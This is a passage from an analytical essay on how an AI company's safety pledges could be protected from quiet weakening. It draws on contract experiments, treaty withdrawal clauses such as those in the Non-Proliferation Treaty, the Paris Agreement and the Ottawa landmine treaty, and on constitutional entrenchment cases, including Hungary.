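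A company that weakens a pledge and then releases a profitable model has an obvious ulterior motive, and its rivals, watchdogs and former employees will point it out. Its explanation will therefore probably help it less than new information helped the president. An amendment clause could require the company to publish evidence that outsiders can check, such as results showing that a test measures nothing, rather than just say it has learned something. Such evidence seems likely to help the company answer an accusation, but Robison didn't compare explanations with and without it.

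### Contracts that leave room to manoeuvre

A company might avoid the penalty for inconsistency by announcing from the start that its pledge is flexible, but an experiment on contracts suggests that this has its own drawback.

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, paid 328 students in Zurich to trade an imaginary product. Each unit was worth 140 to the buyer. It cost the seller 20 to make in four cases out of five and 80 in the fifth. Neither side knew the cost until after they had signed a contract.

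1. The buyer chose a type of contract. A *rigid* contract fixed a single price. A *flexible* contract fixed only a minimum, and let the buyer pick any price from there up to 140 later.
2. Sellers competed for the contract in an auction, which pushed the fixed price or the minimum down to about 40.
3. Both sides learned the seller's cost, and a buyer with a flexible contract chose the price.
4. The seller delivered either normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 more to produce and made the product worth 40 less to the buyer.

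A seller who cared only about money would never choose low quality, so the researchers could treat that choice as retaliation. When costs were low, sellers with rigid contracts received 41 on average and retaliated 6 per cent of the time. Sellers with flexible contracts received more, 51 on average, but retaliated 25 per cent of the time.

Fehr and colleagues explain this by treating the contract as a reference point. A seller who has agreed to one price expects that price, but a seller who has agreed to a range hopes for something near the top and feels cheated when the buyer picks something near the bottom. Rigid contracts made trade impossible when costs were high, but buyers still earned more from them overall (77.9 per contract against 68.9). That ranking depends on the numbers in the game, and would have reversed if high costs had been more common.

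The width of the price range also affected quality. In one variation, the researchers lowered the maximum price from 140 to 95, which left only one possible price when costs were high. The share of normal quality in those cases rose from 70 to 95 per cent, although buyers paid slightly less. In another variation, a random draw replaced the auction in setting the terms, and the share of normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94 to 84 per cent. People seem to accept a firm term more readily when they think the process that set it was fair, which is a problem for a pledge that a company writes alone.

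A promise to deploy a model only once its risks are "sufficiently minimized" resembles the flexible contract. Staff and regulators can each hope for a strict reading, then feel cheated when the company later picks a looser one, even though it has stayed within the text. A promise to use one of two named tests still gives the company some flexibility but leaves much less room for disappointment.

A later experiment suggests that a pledge needn't avoid all mention of amendment. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2015), in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, pooled earlier and new sessions for a total of 692 students, and added a version in which the buyer could discard the contract and set a new price. The seller had no veto, much like the people who rely on a safety pledge.

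Sellers took a rigid, fixed-price contract seriously even though the buyer could replace it at will. When costs were low and the buyer kept to the fixed price, sellers retaliated 6 per cent of the time, exactly as often as when revision was impossible. When costs were high, buyers revised 80 per cent of the rigid contracts, raising the price so that trade could go ahead. Sellers retaliated in 15 per cent of high-cost trades under rigid contracts, about as often as under flexible ones. They retaliated much more when buyers revised a contract to take a larger share for themselves. Overall, buyers did best with a rigid contract that they revised when they needed to.

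A company could make a pledge flexible by wording it vaguely or by allowing precise terms to be revised. In these experiments, vague terms caused resentment, but the mere possibility of revising a definite term did not. This evidence suggests that a precise commitment with a known procedure for changing it is better than a loose commitment that never needs changing. The parallel with safety pledges is imperfect, because the sellers gained from most of the revisions they accepted. People who rely on a safety pledge gain when a company replaces a useless test with a better one, but they often lose when it drops a safeguard.

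Fehr and colleagues also tested a kind of advance warning. Buyers with flexible contracts could announce what they planned to pay if costs turned out low and if they turned out high. The announcements were not binding, and buyers made them for only about half of these contracts. Even so, retaliation in the low-cost cases fell from 23 to 12 per cent. A company could similarly list in advance the discoveries that would lead it to revise a pledge. This would also make it harder to pass off an ordinary commercial motive as learning, since readers could check the stated reason against the list.

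### Regaining trust, and inheriting a promise

In 2006 Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow published an experiment on how trust recovers. People repeatedly decided whether to hand money to a partner. Any money they handed over grew, and the partner decided how much to give back. After a partner had kept everything, trust recovered if the partner then behaved well for several rounds, and it recovered faster if the partner promised to do better. If the partner had also lied beforehand, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and a run of good behaviour. Deleting a commitment without saying so is more like the case involving a lie than an announced weakening is, so a company that hides an unpopular change to avoid a temporary loss of trust may be risking lasting damage.

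In a 2008 experiment, Christoph Vanberg tested why people keep promises. Pairs of people exchanged messages, and many promised to be generous if they were chosen to divide some money. Vanberg then switched some of the partners, so that the person dividing the money faced a stranger who had received a similar promise from somebody else. The strangers expected just as much, but people kept their own promises much more often than promises made by others. This gives some support to Elster's worry about successors. A founder may feel bound by a pledge in a way that the next chief executive won't, even if staff and customers still rely on it just as much.

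### From presidents and students to companies

Most of these surveys asked people to judge hypothetical events that did not affect them. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out that Tomz showed audience costs exist but did not compare them with the costs of going to war. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the penalty is large enough to change what a president does. The problem is greater for companies. A 12-point fall in approval is weak evidence of whether an engineer would resign or a customer would cancel a contract, and even weaker evidence of whether either loss would outweigh the revenue from a new model.

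The surveys also sampled the public, so they cannot show how the specialists in Lohmann's theory would react. In the contract games, Fehr and colleagues shuffled the groups every round to minimise the role of reputation, whereas an AI company deals with the same staff, regulators and large customers for years. These parties can punish the company for longer, but they also have time to find out whether its reasons for changing a promise were good.

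The evidence therefore bears most directly on whether a company should give reasons, and somewhat on whether it should say in advance when it would change course. It cannot show how long a notice period should be, because none of these experiments varied the delay between announcing a change and making it. It is even less informative about outside approval, because the buyers in the revision game needed nobody's consent, and the military experts in the surveys could agree with the president but had no power to refuse.

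## Treaties: withdrawal clauses and how states have used them

Treaties provide some evidence on notice periods, because most let a state withdraw on terms fixed in advance, and those terms vary widely.

A *withdrawal clause* lets one state leave a treaty lawfully while the others stay bound by it. Amending a treaty usually requires the agreement of many members, but a state can use a withdrawal clause without anyone's consent. Withdrawal is therefore the closer parallel to a company weakening its own safety pledge, which the company can also do alone.

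### How withdrawal clauses work

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state leaving on either of these grounds must give at least twelve months' notice.

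Negotiators can replace this default with their own terms. They can bar states from giving notice in the first few years, set a longer or shorter notice period, require states to give reasons, or keep some obligations in force after withdrawal.

| Clause | Earliest notice | Notice period | Reasons | Special terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, Articles 54 and 56 | Any time, if exit is allowed at all | At least 12 months, if the treaty sets no terms | None in these articles | All parties together can agree to an earlier exit |
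| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X | Any time | 3 months, to all parties and the UN Security Council | A statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision | The leaving state judges the events itself |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Article XV | Any time | 6 months, to the other party | The same | The same |
| Paris Agreement, Article 28 | 3 years after it takes effect for that state | 1 year | None | Leaving the parent climate convention also ends membership |
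| Ottawa landmine treaty, Article 20 | Any time | 6 months, to all parties, the UN depositary and the Security Council | A full explanation | A state at war when the 6 months end must stay until the war is over |
| Energy Charter Treaty, Article 47 | 5 years after it takes effect for that state | 1 year | None | Existing investments stay protected for 20 years |

Under the arms-control wording, a state may leave only if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) points out that the state decides for itself whether this has happened. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. The treaty ended six months later, and two days after that the United States broke ground on a missile-defence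 site in Alaska. Most treaties outside arms control don't require a state to give reasons for leaving, and Helfer found that a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs.

*Article XV*, part of a draft treaty on dangerous AI from If Anyone Builds It, keeps the arms-control formula but extends the notice to twelve months. It requires the withdrawing state to spend that time helping an international agency certify that the state will be unable to build dangerous AI systems after it leaves. The older treaties don't require this, so a state can use the notice period to prepare to do what they forbid.

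The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy projects, has a survival clause that continues to protect existing investments after a state withdraws. Italy left the treaty at the start of 2016 and soon afterwards refused the British company Rockhopper permission to produce oil off its coast. Because Rockhopper had invested before Italy left, it could still bring a claim, and in 2022 arbitrators awarded it about 190 million euros. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 over a problem with one of the arbitrators, but by then Italy had spent years defending the claim. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) reports that survival clauses of ten to twenty years are common in investment treaties. They suit investments because an investor who has built a power station can't move it if the host country changes its policy.

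### Which terms states choose

States seldom promise to keep a treaty for ever. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Seventy per cent had a withdrawal clause and 19 per cent had an escape clause. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. Her opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, adds that the typical agreement runs for a fixed term, as do more than 80 per cent of the economic agreements.

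Notice periods vary widely. *I am leaving EU* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reports that they differ from the Vienna Convention's twelve months in more than half of Koremenos's sample. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) covers 619 environmental treaties signed between 1994 and 2014. About 34 per cent required exactly twelve months' notice, just over a quarter required less, and about 2 per cent required more. The remaining 36 per cent or so gave no notice period.

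Koremenos found that the terms depend on what worries the negotiators. Notice periods tend to be longer where each state would gain by cheating while the others comply. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), an earlier study of 86 agreements, found the same pattern. Initial waiting periods tend to be longer where governments face the kind of time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. An AI company's safety pledge can have both problems. Treaty practice would suggest giving such a pledge both a long notice period and an initial period in which the company cannot weaken it. But this is only evidence of what negotiators choose, and their choices may not be good ones.

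### Whether an exit makes promises bigger or cheaper

Helfer's 2005 article makes the best-known case for allowing exit. A government negotiating a treaty cannot know how the treaty will turn out. If leaving is impossible, a cautious government will refuse to sign, or will insist on terms weak enough to be acceptable whatever happens. An exit clause insures against a bad outcome, so more states can join and they can accept more demanding obligations. Leaving is also public, whereas a state that feels trapped may stay in the treaty and cheat in secret.

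Helfer also sets out the case against easy withdrawal. If leaving is easy, states will do it, or threaten to, whenever a treaty becomes inconvenient. Even before anyone leaves, a state that expects its partners to go has less reason to spend money on complying. A strict withdrawal clause can also keep out states that never meant to comply. Helfer concludes that negotiators need terms strict enough to deter opportunists but not so strict that states refuse to join or break the rules. He doubts that negotiators can get this balance exactly right.

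Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. States had withdrawn from only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period, so exit clauses don't usually lead to mass departures. But these counts don't settle the argument over exit clauses, because states have little reason to leave treaties that require nothing difficult, and nobody can observe what they would have promised if they couldn't leave.

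Peacock and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they looked at which treaties states chose to sign. States were more likely to sign an environmental treaty if its notice period was longer than twelve months. This would make sense if states worry about others leaving as well as wanting an easy way out themselves. The finding rests on very few treaties, about a dozen (2 per cent of 619). If it holds for companies, a long notice period might make rivals more willing to match a pledge, because they would be warned before the first company dropped it.

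States have also left organisations that made no provision for leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and in the previous decade the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization. They all returned within a few years and went along with the pretence that they had only stopped taking part for a while. Some paid part of the dues they had missed. Helfer suggests that forbidding exit may therefore not be the best way to keep states cooperating. But the ban may have made it easier for these states to return, because everyone could pretend they had never left.

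Negotiators can also require a state that leaves to pay those that remain, though historical examples are rare. Belgium, France, Italy and Switzerland formed a currency union in 1865, and in 1885 its members agreed that any state leaving it must buy back its silver held by the other members' banks. Silver had lost much of its value against gold, so this would have been expensive. Huysmans and Crombez suggest that the clause may explain why the union lasted until Switzerland left in 1926.

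### When states leave, and what it costs them

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a policy brief by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), draws on 488 exits from international organisations since 1914. It describes withdrawals as usually strategic, costly and temporary, with many states leaving to force a change and later returning. The United States, for example, left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 1984 and returned in 2003 after the agency had dealt with some US complaints.

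In the roughly 200 withdrawals from international organisations between 1945 and 2014, geopolitics mattered more than domestic nationalism. States tended to leave when their interests had diverged from those of other members, and one departure made others more likely. However, in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that departures generally destroy the organisation. These findings give some support to the worry that competitors will use one company's weakened pledge as an excuse to weaken theirs, but less to the idea that the practice of making pledges would then collapse.

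A state that leaves an international organisation might lose the trust of others, because joining one is one way for a government to bind itself. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), also by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, predicts that market analysts and other governments will trust such a state less. In *Damaged Relations* (2023), the political scientist Averell Schmidt measured one part of this loss by asking whether states become less willing to join treaties with a country that has withdrawn from one.

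Schmidt collected 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties from 1945 to 2010 and found 572 cases in which one state left while others stayed. The main analysis uses the 222 cases in which the state was the first to leave, because later exits may be reactions to the first. For each case, Schmidt matched the states still in the treaty with similar states that had never joined it. Before the exit, the two groups had been joining treaties with the leaving state at similar rates, so a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the exit.

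In the seven years after a state announced its exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with it than the comparison group did. For a treaty with 25 other members, that means about 29 fewer ratifications than the expected 368. States outside the treaty didn't change their behaviour, although they also knew about the exit. Schmidt attributes this difference to the remaining members' direct experience of a broken commitment, whose consequences they often had to bear. The effect was larger when the exit attracted more public attention.

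This penalty is modest, but states face it even when they leave lawfully, so following the correct procedure doesn't fully protect them. The results also suggest that the reaction to a weakened safety pledge will come mainly from people who relied on it, such as staff who joined because of it. A company that watches only general public opinion could easily miss this reaction.

### North Korea and the last day of notice

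North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In early 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, demanded access to two places where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, citing this demand and a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea. The withdrawal was to take effect three months later, on 12 June.

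During the three-month notice period, the Security Council urged North Korea to reconsider, and the United States opened talks. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea announced that it was suspending it for "as long as it considers necessary". In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors.

That agreement broke down in late 2002. On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

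North Korea's argument that it had only one day of notice left to serve is weak. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice before the notice takes effect, but neither it nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty mentions suspending a notice and resuming it years later. If North Korea had in effect revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give the other parties another three months' notice and a new statement of reasons. The other members never formally settled the matter. At later conferences, the chair kept custody of North Korea's nameplate so that the delegates wouldn't have to decide whether it was still a member.

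The notice period for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave other states time to negotiate with North Korea in 1993, but almost none in 2003. A company could similarly announce that it will weaken its pledge, shelve the change when staff object, and revive it two years later as if the notice period had already passed.

### Two American exits from the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement took effect on 4 November 2016. President Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave, but Article 28 barred parties from giving notice of withdrawal in the first three years. His government gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first day it could, and the exit took effect a year later, the day after the presidential election that Trump lost. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside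 the agreement.

Trump ordered a second exit from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025. The three-year bar on giving notice had expired, so the United States could give notice a week later, and it left on 27 January 2026. The first exit took almost three and a half years from announcement to effect, and the second took about one year under the same clause. An initial bar therefore delays withdrawal only during a commitment's first few years.

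In 2017 Trump said that the United States would stop implementing the Paris Agreement that same day, even though the withdrawal clause delayed its formal exit. His 2025 executive order declared that the government would treat the withdrawal as effective as soon as it gave notice. The agreement also lets each country set its own emissions target and imposes no penalty for missing it. The clause delayed the loss of membership and made it easy for the next president to reverse course, but it did little to keep American climate policy in place.

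In 2017, the United States could have left the Paris Agreement faster by withdrawing from its parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, because a state that leaves the convention automatically leaves the agreement. The convention's three-year bar on withdrawal had expired long before, so the United States could have left both in a year. It chose not to, but in January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from the convention as well. A future president will need to bring the country back into the convention before it can rejoin the Paris Agreement. A company could create a similar shortcut if it puts a safety pledge with a long notice period inside a broader policy that has none.

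### Five exits from the landmine ban

The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines and requires six months' notice to withdraw. In 2025 five members that border Russia decided to leave, arguing that the invasion of Ukraine had changed their security situation. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June and left on 27 December. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

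Warner (2025), who writes on international relations, called the withdrawals "a bad omen" that reduces the value of treaties in general. Schmidt's results suggest that the effect is limited to the treaty's other members, but there are more than 160 of them, which is most of the world's countries.

It is hard to say whether these states were learning or backsliding. A military need for mines is the most predictable reason for dropping a ban on them, so it is a poor one by the test of time inconsistency. But Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when few people expected a land war in Europe as large as the one that began in 2022. The five governments explained their decisions publicly, and their parliaments voted on them. None of the five states changed its mind during the six-month wait, probably because the threat that had persuaded them to withdraw was still there.

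Article 20 is much stricter with a state already at war, which must remain a member until the war ends. The Geneva Conventions on the treatment of war victims have a similar rule, because these treaties matter most in wartime. Ukraine therefore could not leave, and in July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several other members objected. The wartime rule also gives a threatened country a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Similarly, a company that could not weaken a safety pledge during a crisis would have a reason to weaken it beforehand.

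### What slowed states down

States that formally withdraw from treaties nearly always wait out the notice period. Only 2 of the 222 exits that Schmidt studied departed from the timing in the treaty's clause. The data exclude states that stopped complying without giving notice, and they don't show how withdrawing states behave during the notice period.

A notice period can prevent a withdrawal if someone acts before it ends. In October 2016 South Africa gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, which requires a year's warning. Within months a South African court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and the government revoked the notice in March 2017. The Gambia also gave notice but revoked it after a new president took office. Burundi gave notice at about the same time, and nothing stopped it from leaving. The United States once gave notice that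 it was leaving the Warsaw Convention, which limited what airlines had to pay accident victims, but revoked the notice after winning the changes it wanted.

In each of the reversals, someone had a reason and the power to act during the notice period. The five states leaving the Ottawa treaty had broad support at home, and no other member could stop them, so the notice period did little more than set their departure date. The Paris Agreement's initial bar on withdrawal slowed exit most, because it lasted long enough for an election to change the government. Survival clauses don't delay exit, but they limit what a state gains from it, as long as someone, such as an investor, can enforce them.

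The duty to give reasons does not seem to have slowed any state's withdrawal. The United States, North Korea and the five European states all had reasons to give, and no outside body could reject them. Stated reasons may still help Lohmann's expert audience judge the decision later.

### What a company's pledge lacks

If a state tries to leave a treaty without following the withdrawal clause, international law treats the attempt as ineffective, so the state remains a member and is in breach if it stops complying. Other members have the right to object, and the depositary, often the United Nations, officially records when each notice arrived. North Korea's case shows that these rules can achieve little against a determined government, but even there the other members had a legal basis for disputing the date of its withdrawal. If a company ignores the notice period in its own voluntary pledge,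 the pledge by itself gives nobody an equivalent claim.

A state also usually cannot withdraw from one article of a treaty and keep the rest, unless the treaty allows it or the parties agree. Trinidad and Tobago tried to avoid this limit in 1998. It left an agreement that let individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, then rejoined with a reservation excluding complaints about the death penalty. The committee refused to give effect to the reservation, and the country left altogether in 2000. A company, by contrast, can delete one sentence from its safety framework and keep the rest, which attracts less attention than abandoning the whole document.

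After a state leaves a treaty, the text stays in force for the other members. Outsiders can still compare the state's conduct with the rules it left, and the state can rejoin on the old terms, as the United States did with the Paris Agreement in 2021. When a company weakens its pledge, the new text replaces the old one, and no other member remains bound by the earlier version.

States sometimes make binding promises on their own. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, even though no other state had promised anything in return. The ruling rests on international law between states, so it does not extend to a company's published policy.

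A state cannot shorten the Paris Agreement's one-year notice period for withdrawal on its own, because changing the clause requires the other members' agreement. To get the same protection, a company would have to make its pledge's notice clause apply to changes to the clause itself (self-entrenchment), and someone outside the company would have to be able to insist on it.

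## Constitutions: rules that protect themselves from change

When a member leaves a treaty improperly, the other members can object. Constitutions mostly have to work without outsiders who can object, because the politicians a constitution restrains are often the people who can amend it. A company is in the same position with its own safety pledge.

*Constitutional Amendment Rules* (Dixon, 2011) reports that nearly every national constitution now has an amendment clause. Scholars disagree, however, about what makes amendment difficult in practice. Drafters have tried many ways to entrench rules, some much more successful than others.

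### Five ways to make a rule hard to change

The simplest device is a *supermajority*, a requirement for a larger share of the votes than a simple majority. An amendment to Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, needs two-thirds of the members of parliament and two-thirds of the votes in the chamber that represents the states. How hard this is to reach depends on who holds the seats at the time. In March 2025 the outgoing parliament loosened the constitutional limit on borrowing a week before its newly elected successor met. Two parties that opposed the package would together have had enough seats in the new parliament to block it.

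Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, must pass a constitutional amendment twice in identical words, with an election between the two votes. In *The Constitution*, the Riksdag explains that this allows time for reflection and lets voters elect members who share their view of the amendment. A waiting period alone would also allow time for reflection, but it would not give voters a chance to change who casts the second vote.

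The length of the wait depends on how soon the next election follows the first vote. The Riksdag first approved an amendment on abortion, citizenship and criminal associations on 20 May 2026 and confirmed it on 11 November, as it reported in *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). If it had held the first vote just after an election, it would normally have had to wait almost four years.

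Australia puts amendments to a referendum. A proposal needs a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states. Voters have approved only 8 of 45 proposals. In 1977 a plan to hold elections for both houses of parliament on the same day won 62 per cent of the national vote but failed because only three states supported it.

Some constitutions contain *unamendable clauses*. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects the country's division into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Article 146 still lets the German people replace the whole Basic Law with a new constitution. *Made to Be Broken*, an interview in The Sun with the constitutional scholar Richard Albert, describes a more ambitious attempt. In 1669 John Locke wrote a constitution for Carolina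 that nobody was ever supposed to amend, and it failed.

Finally, a court can review amendments. India's constitution didn't expressly limit what parliament could amend, but in *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973) the Supreme Court held, by seven judges to six, that no amendment may destroy the constitution's "basic structure". Within days the government appointed one of the dissenters as chief justice, passing over three more senior judges from the majority. In 1976 parliament amended the constitution to bar courts from questioning amendments, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck that provision down.

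The Indian court therefore refused to let parliament remove its power of review. But the judges had created that power themselves, in a case decided by one vote. Elster worried about this kind of unchecked authority.

### Protecting the rule that does the protecting

An entrenched rule is only as secure as the rule that entrenches it. Suppose a parliament wants to protect its upper house from abolition.

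1. It passes a law stating that the upper house shall continue to exist. A later parliament can repeal this law by an ordinary majority.
2. It adds a section stating that nobody may abolish the upper house without a referendum. A later parliament can repeal this section by an ordinary majority, and then abolish the house by another.
3. It could add another section to protect the referendum requirement, but that section would need protection too, and so on without end.
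4. Instead, it makes the referendum section cover itself, so that repealing the section also requires a referendum. No route by ordinary majority remains.

The Australian state of New South Wales took the last approach in 1929. Its conservative government feared that the Labor Party would abolish the upper house, so it passed a law, section 7A, that required a referendum to abolish the house or to repeal section 7A itself. Labor won the next election, and both houses passed one bill to repeal the section and another to abolish the upper house, without a referendum on either. Members of the upper house, including Arthur Trethowan, asked the courts to stop the bills from going to the governor for signature.

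In *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932), the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal, ruled that the repeal needed a referendum. The wording of section 7A was necessary for this result but not sufficient. A British statute of 1865, which the New South Wales parliament could not repeal, let colonial parliaments change their own constitutions only in the "manner and form" that the law in force required. Section 7A held because this higher law supported it and an independent court enforced it. Voters refused to abolish the upper house in 1961, and it still exists.

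Section 268 of New Zealand's Electoral Act 1993 protects six provisions, including the voting age and the three-year term of parliament. Changing them requires three-quarters of all members of parliament or a majority in a referendum. Section 268 doesn't list itself, so an ordinary majority in parliament could repeal it and then raise the voting age. No government has done so, and the main parties have respected this rule and its predecessor since 1956. Each party has reason to fear how its rivals would change the electoral rules if the custom broke down.

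Hungary shows how a rule that restricts constitutional change can fail if it doesn't also protect itself. In 1995, parliament amended the constitution to require a four-fifths vote before drafting of a new one could begin. The party Fidesz won only two-thirds of the seats in 2010. But an ordinary amendment still needed only two-thirds, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele (2013) told a US commission, so Fidesz used one to delete the four-fifths rule a month into its term.

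A rule that governs its own amendment also raises a logical puzzle. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that an amendment clause cannot validly replace itself, because the new clause would draw its authority from an old clause that it contradicts. H. L. A. Hart replied that there is no contradiction, because the old clause stops applying when the new one takes effect. Peter Suber, in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), argued that legal systems accept self-amendment in practice, whether or not it is logically coherent.

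Hart's point about timing is the useful part for a drafter. The drafter should specify in the clause that it applies to changes to itself, and that the old version governs a change until it takes effect. Otherwise a company could announce a shorter notice period and claim that the shorter period already applied to the announcement.

### Whether amendment rules matter in practice

In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), Lutz examined every amendment to the constitutions of the 50 American states since 1776, then checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. Longer constitutions were amended more often, probably because they contain more details that can go out of date, and harder amendment procedures led to fewer amendments. An equation combining length and difficulty predicted amendment rates close to the real ones.

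Lutz also argued that when a constitution lasts a long time with few amendments, judges usually change its meaning instead. If safety frameworks behave similarly, both findings are further reasons to protect only a short, fixed minimum.

Later work casts doubt on how much the formal rule matters. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2015) examines 790 past and present constitutions. It argues that each country has an "amendment culture", a shared attitude about whether amendment is desirable, and measures it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. This measure predicted amendments better than the formal procedure did. The measures of the procedure were never statistically significant, and their estimated effects were often the opposite of those expected.

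Two simple majorities were enough to amend Sweden's constitution. But by custom, parties did not go ahead with a change that either of the two largest parties, the Social Democrats or the Moderates, opposed (Ruotsi 2025, *Political Consensus in the Balance*).

However, countries often keep their old amendment rule when they write a new constitution, so a low amendment rate in the past may reflect a strict rule as well as a cautious culture. Albert's *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that on Ginsburg and Melton's measure the United States has a frozen culture, because nobody ever amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But Americans did try to amend the Articles. Every state had to agree, and in the 1780s single states blocked proposals for a federal import tax.

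The finding may also hide a one-sided effect. A strict rule can prevent changes that people want, but a lenient rule doesn't make anyone want changes. Countries with equally lenient rules may therefore have very different amendment rates, which weakens the average relationship between strictness and amendment rates even if strict rules do restrain people. The study is still a reason to look at how an AI company has revised earlier pledges before putting much trust in its new amendment clause.

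An amendment rule that is too strict can shorten a constitution's life. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). Albert reports in The Sun that they found the average constitution lasts about 19 years, or 43 years in a democracy. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were fairly easy to amend, if many groups had taken part in writing them, and if they were detailed.

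According to Elkins and colleagues, flexibility matters because people who cannot amend a constitution as circumstances change may eventually replace it. The Articles of Confederation ended this way. They required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment. Delegates who had met to revise them instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had ratified it.

This evidence is correlational, and stable countries may be better at making amendment work. How long a document lasts is also a poor measure of whether its commitments survive. A company could publish a framework under the same name for twenty years while removing every commitment in it. The findings support making amendment possible, but they don't show that easy amendment protects any particular commitment.

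### A supermajority in one party's hands

Hungary's two-thirds rule relied on the assumption that no party would win two-thirds of the seats alone, so an amendment would need support from some opponents. The electoral system made this assumption unsafe. According to Scheppele, Fidesz and its ally won 53 per cent of the vote in 2010 but 68 per cent of the seats in the single-chamber parliament.

Fidesz amended the old constitution twelve times in its first year. In April 2011 it passed a new one by 262 votes to 44, while two opposition parties boycotted the vote, according to D&T's *New constitution passed* (2011).

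The Constitutional Court might have resisted, but a two-thirds majority could also change the rules that protected it. Under the old rules, most of the parties in parliament had to agree on a nominee for judge before parliament voted. Fidesz removed that requirement and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, which gave the party four extra appointments. When the court still struck down some of Fidesz's laws, the party wrote several of them into the constitution. In March 2013 Fidesz barred the court from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments. India's parliament had tried much the same thing in 1976, but the judges there were able to reject the restriction.

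Fidesz then used the threshold to bind its successors. Hungarian *cardinal laws* need a two-thirds vote to change, and Fidesz extended them from constitutional matters to subjects such as family policy and taxation. *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) reports that they covered about 35 areas by 2026. The Fidesz leader, Viktor Orbán, wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments, according to the headline of *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* (Molnár, 2026).

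The first government led by a different party undid these restrictions. In April 2026 the opposition party Tisza won 54 per cent of the vote and 70 per cent of the seats. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) calls this a mirror image of Fidesz's result in 2022. In July Tisza passed a constitutional amendment that ended the president's term, forced four constitutional judges to retire and reduced the number of cardinal laws. The amendment passed by 139 votes to 6, and Fidesz boycotted the vote (ABC News, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026).

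Even some people who wanted Fidesz's system gone disliked the procedure. *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026) accepts that the president's conduct could justify his removal. But the public had only five days to comment, and the official explanation for removing him did little more than cite the voters' mandate. The government called the amendment temporary and promised a new constitution with broad support. On 5 December it announced that drafting had begun and that the public could comment on the process until 15 January, according to Хартия'97's *В Венгрии начали работу над проектом новой конституции* (2026).

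A higher threshold might have helped, but the lawyer Beáta Bakó argues in *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) for adding voters from outside parliament. Changes to electoral law would need approval in a referendum, and parliament would need local governments' consent before taking away their powers. Bakó would protect only a few such subjects and leave the rest to ordinary majorities. In companies too, a supermajority requirement restrains people only if some of the necessary votes belong to someone with different interests.

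### Entrenchment through interests and institutions

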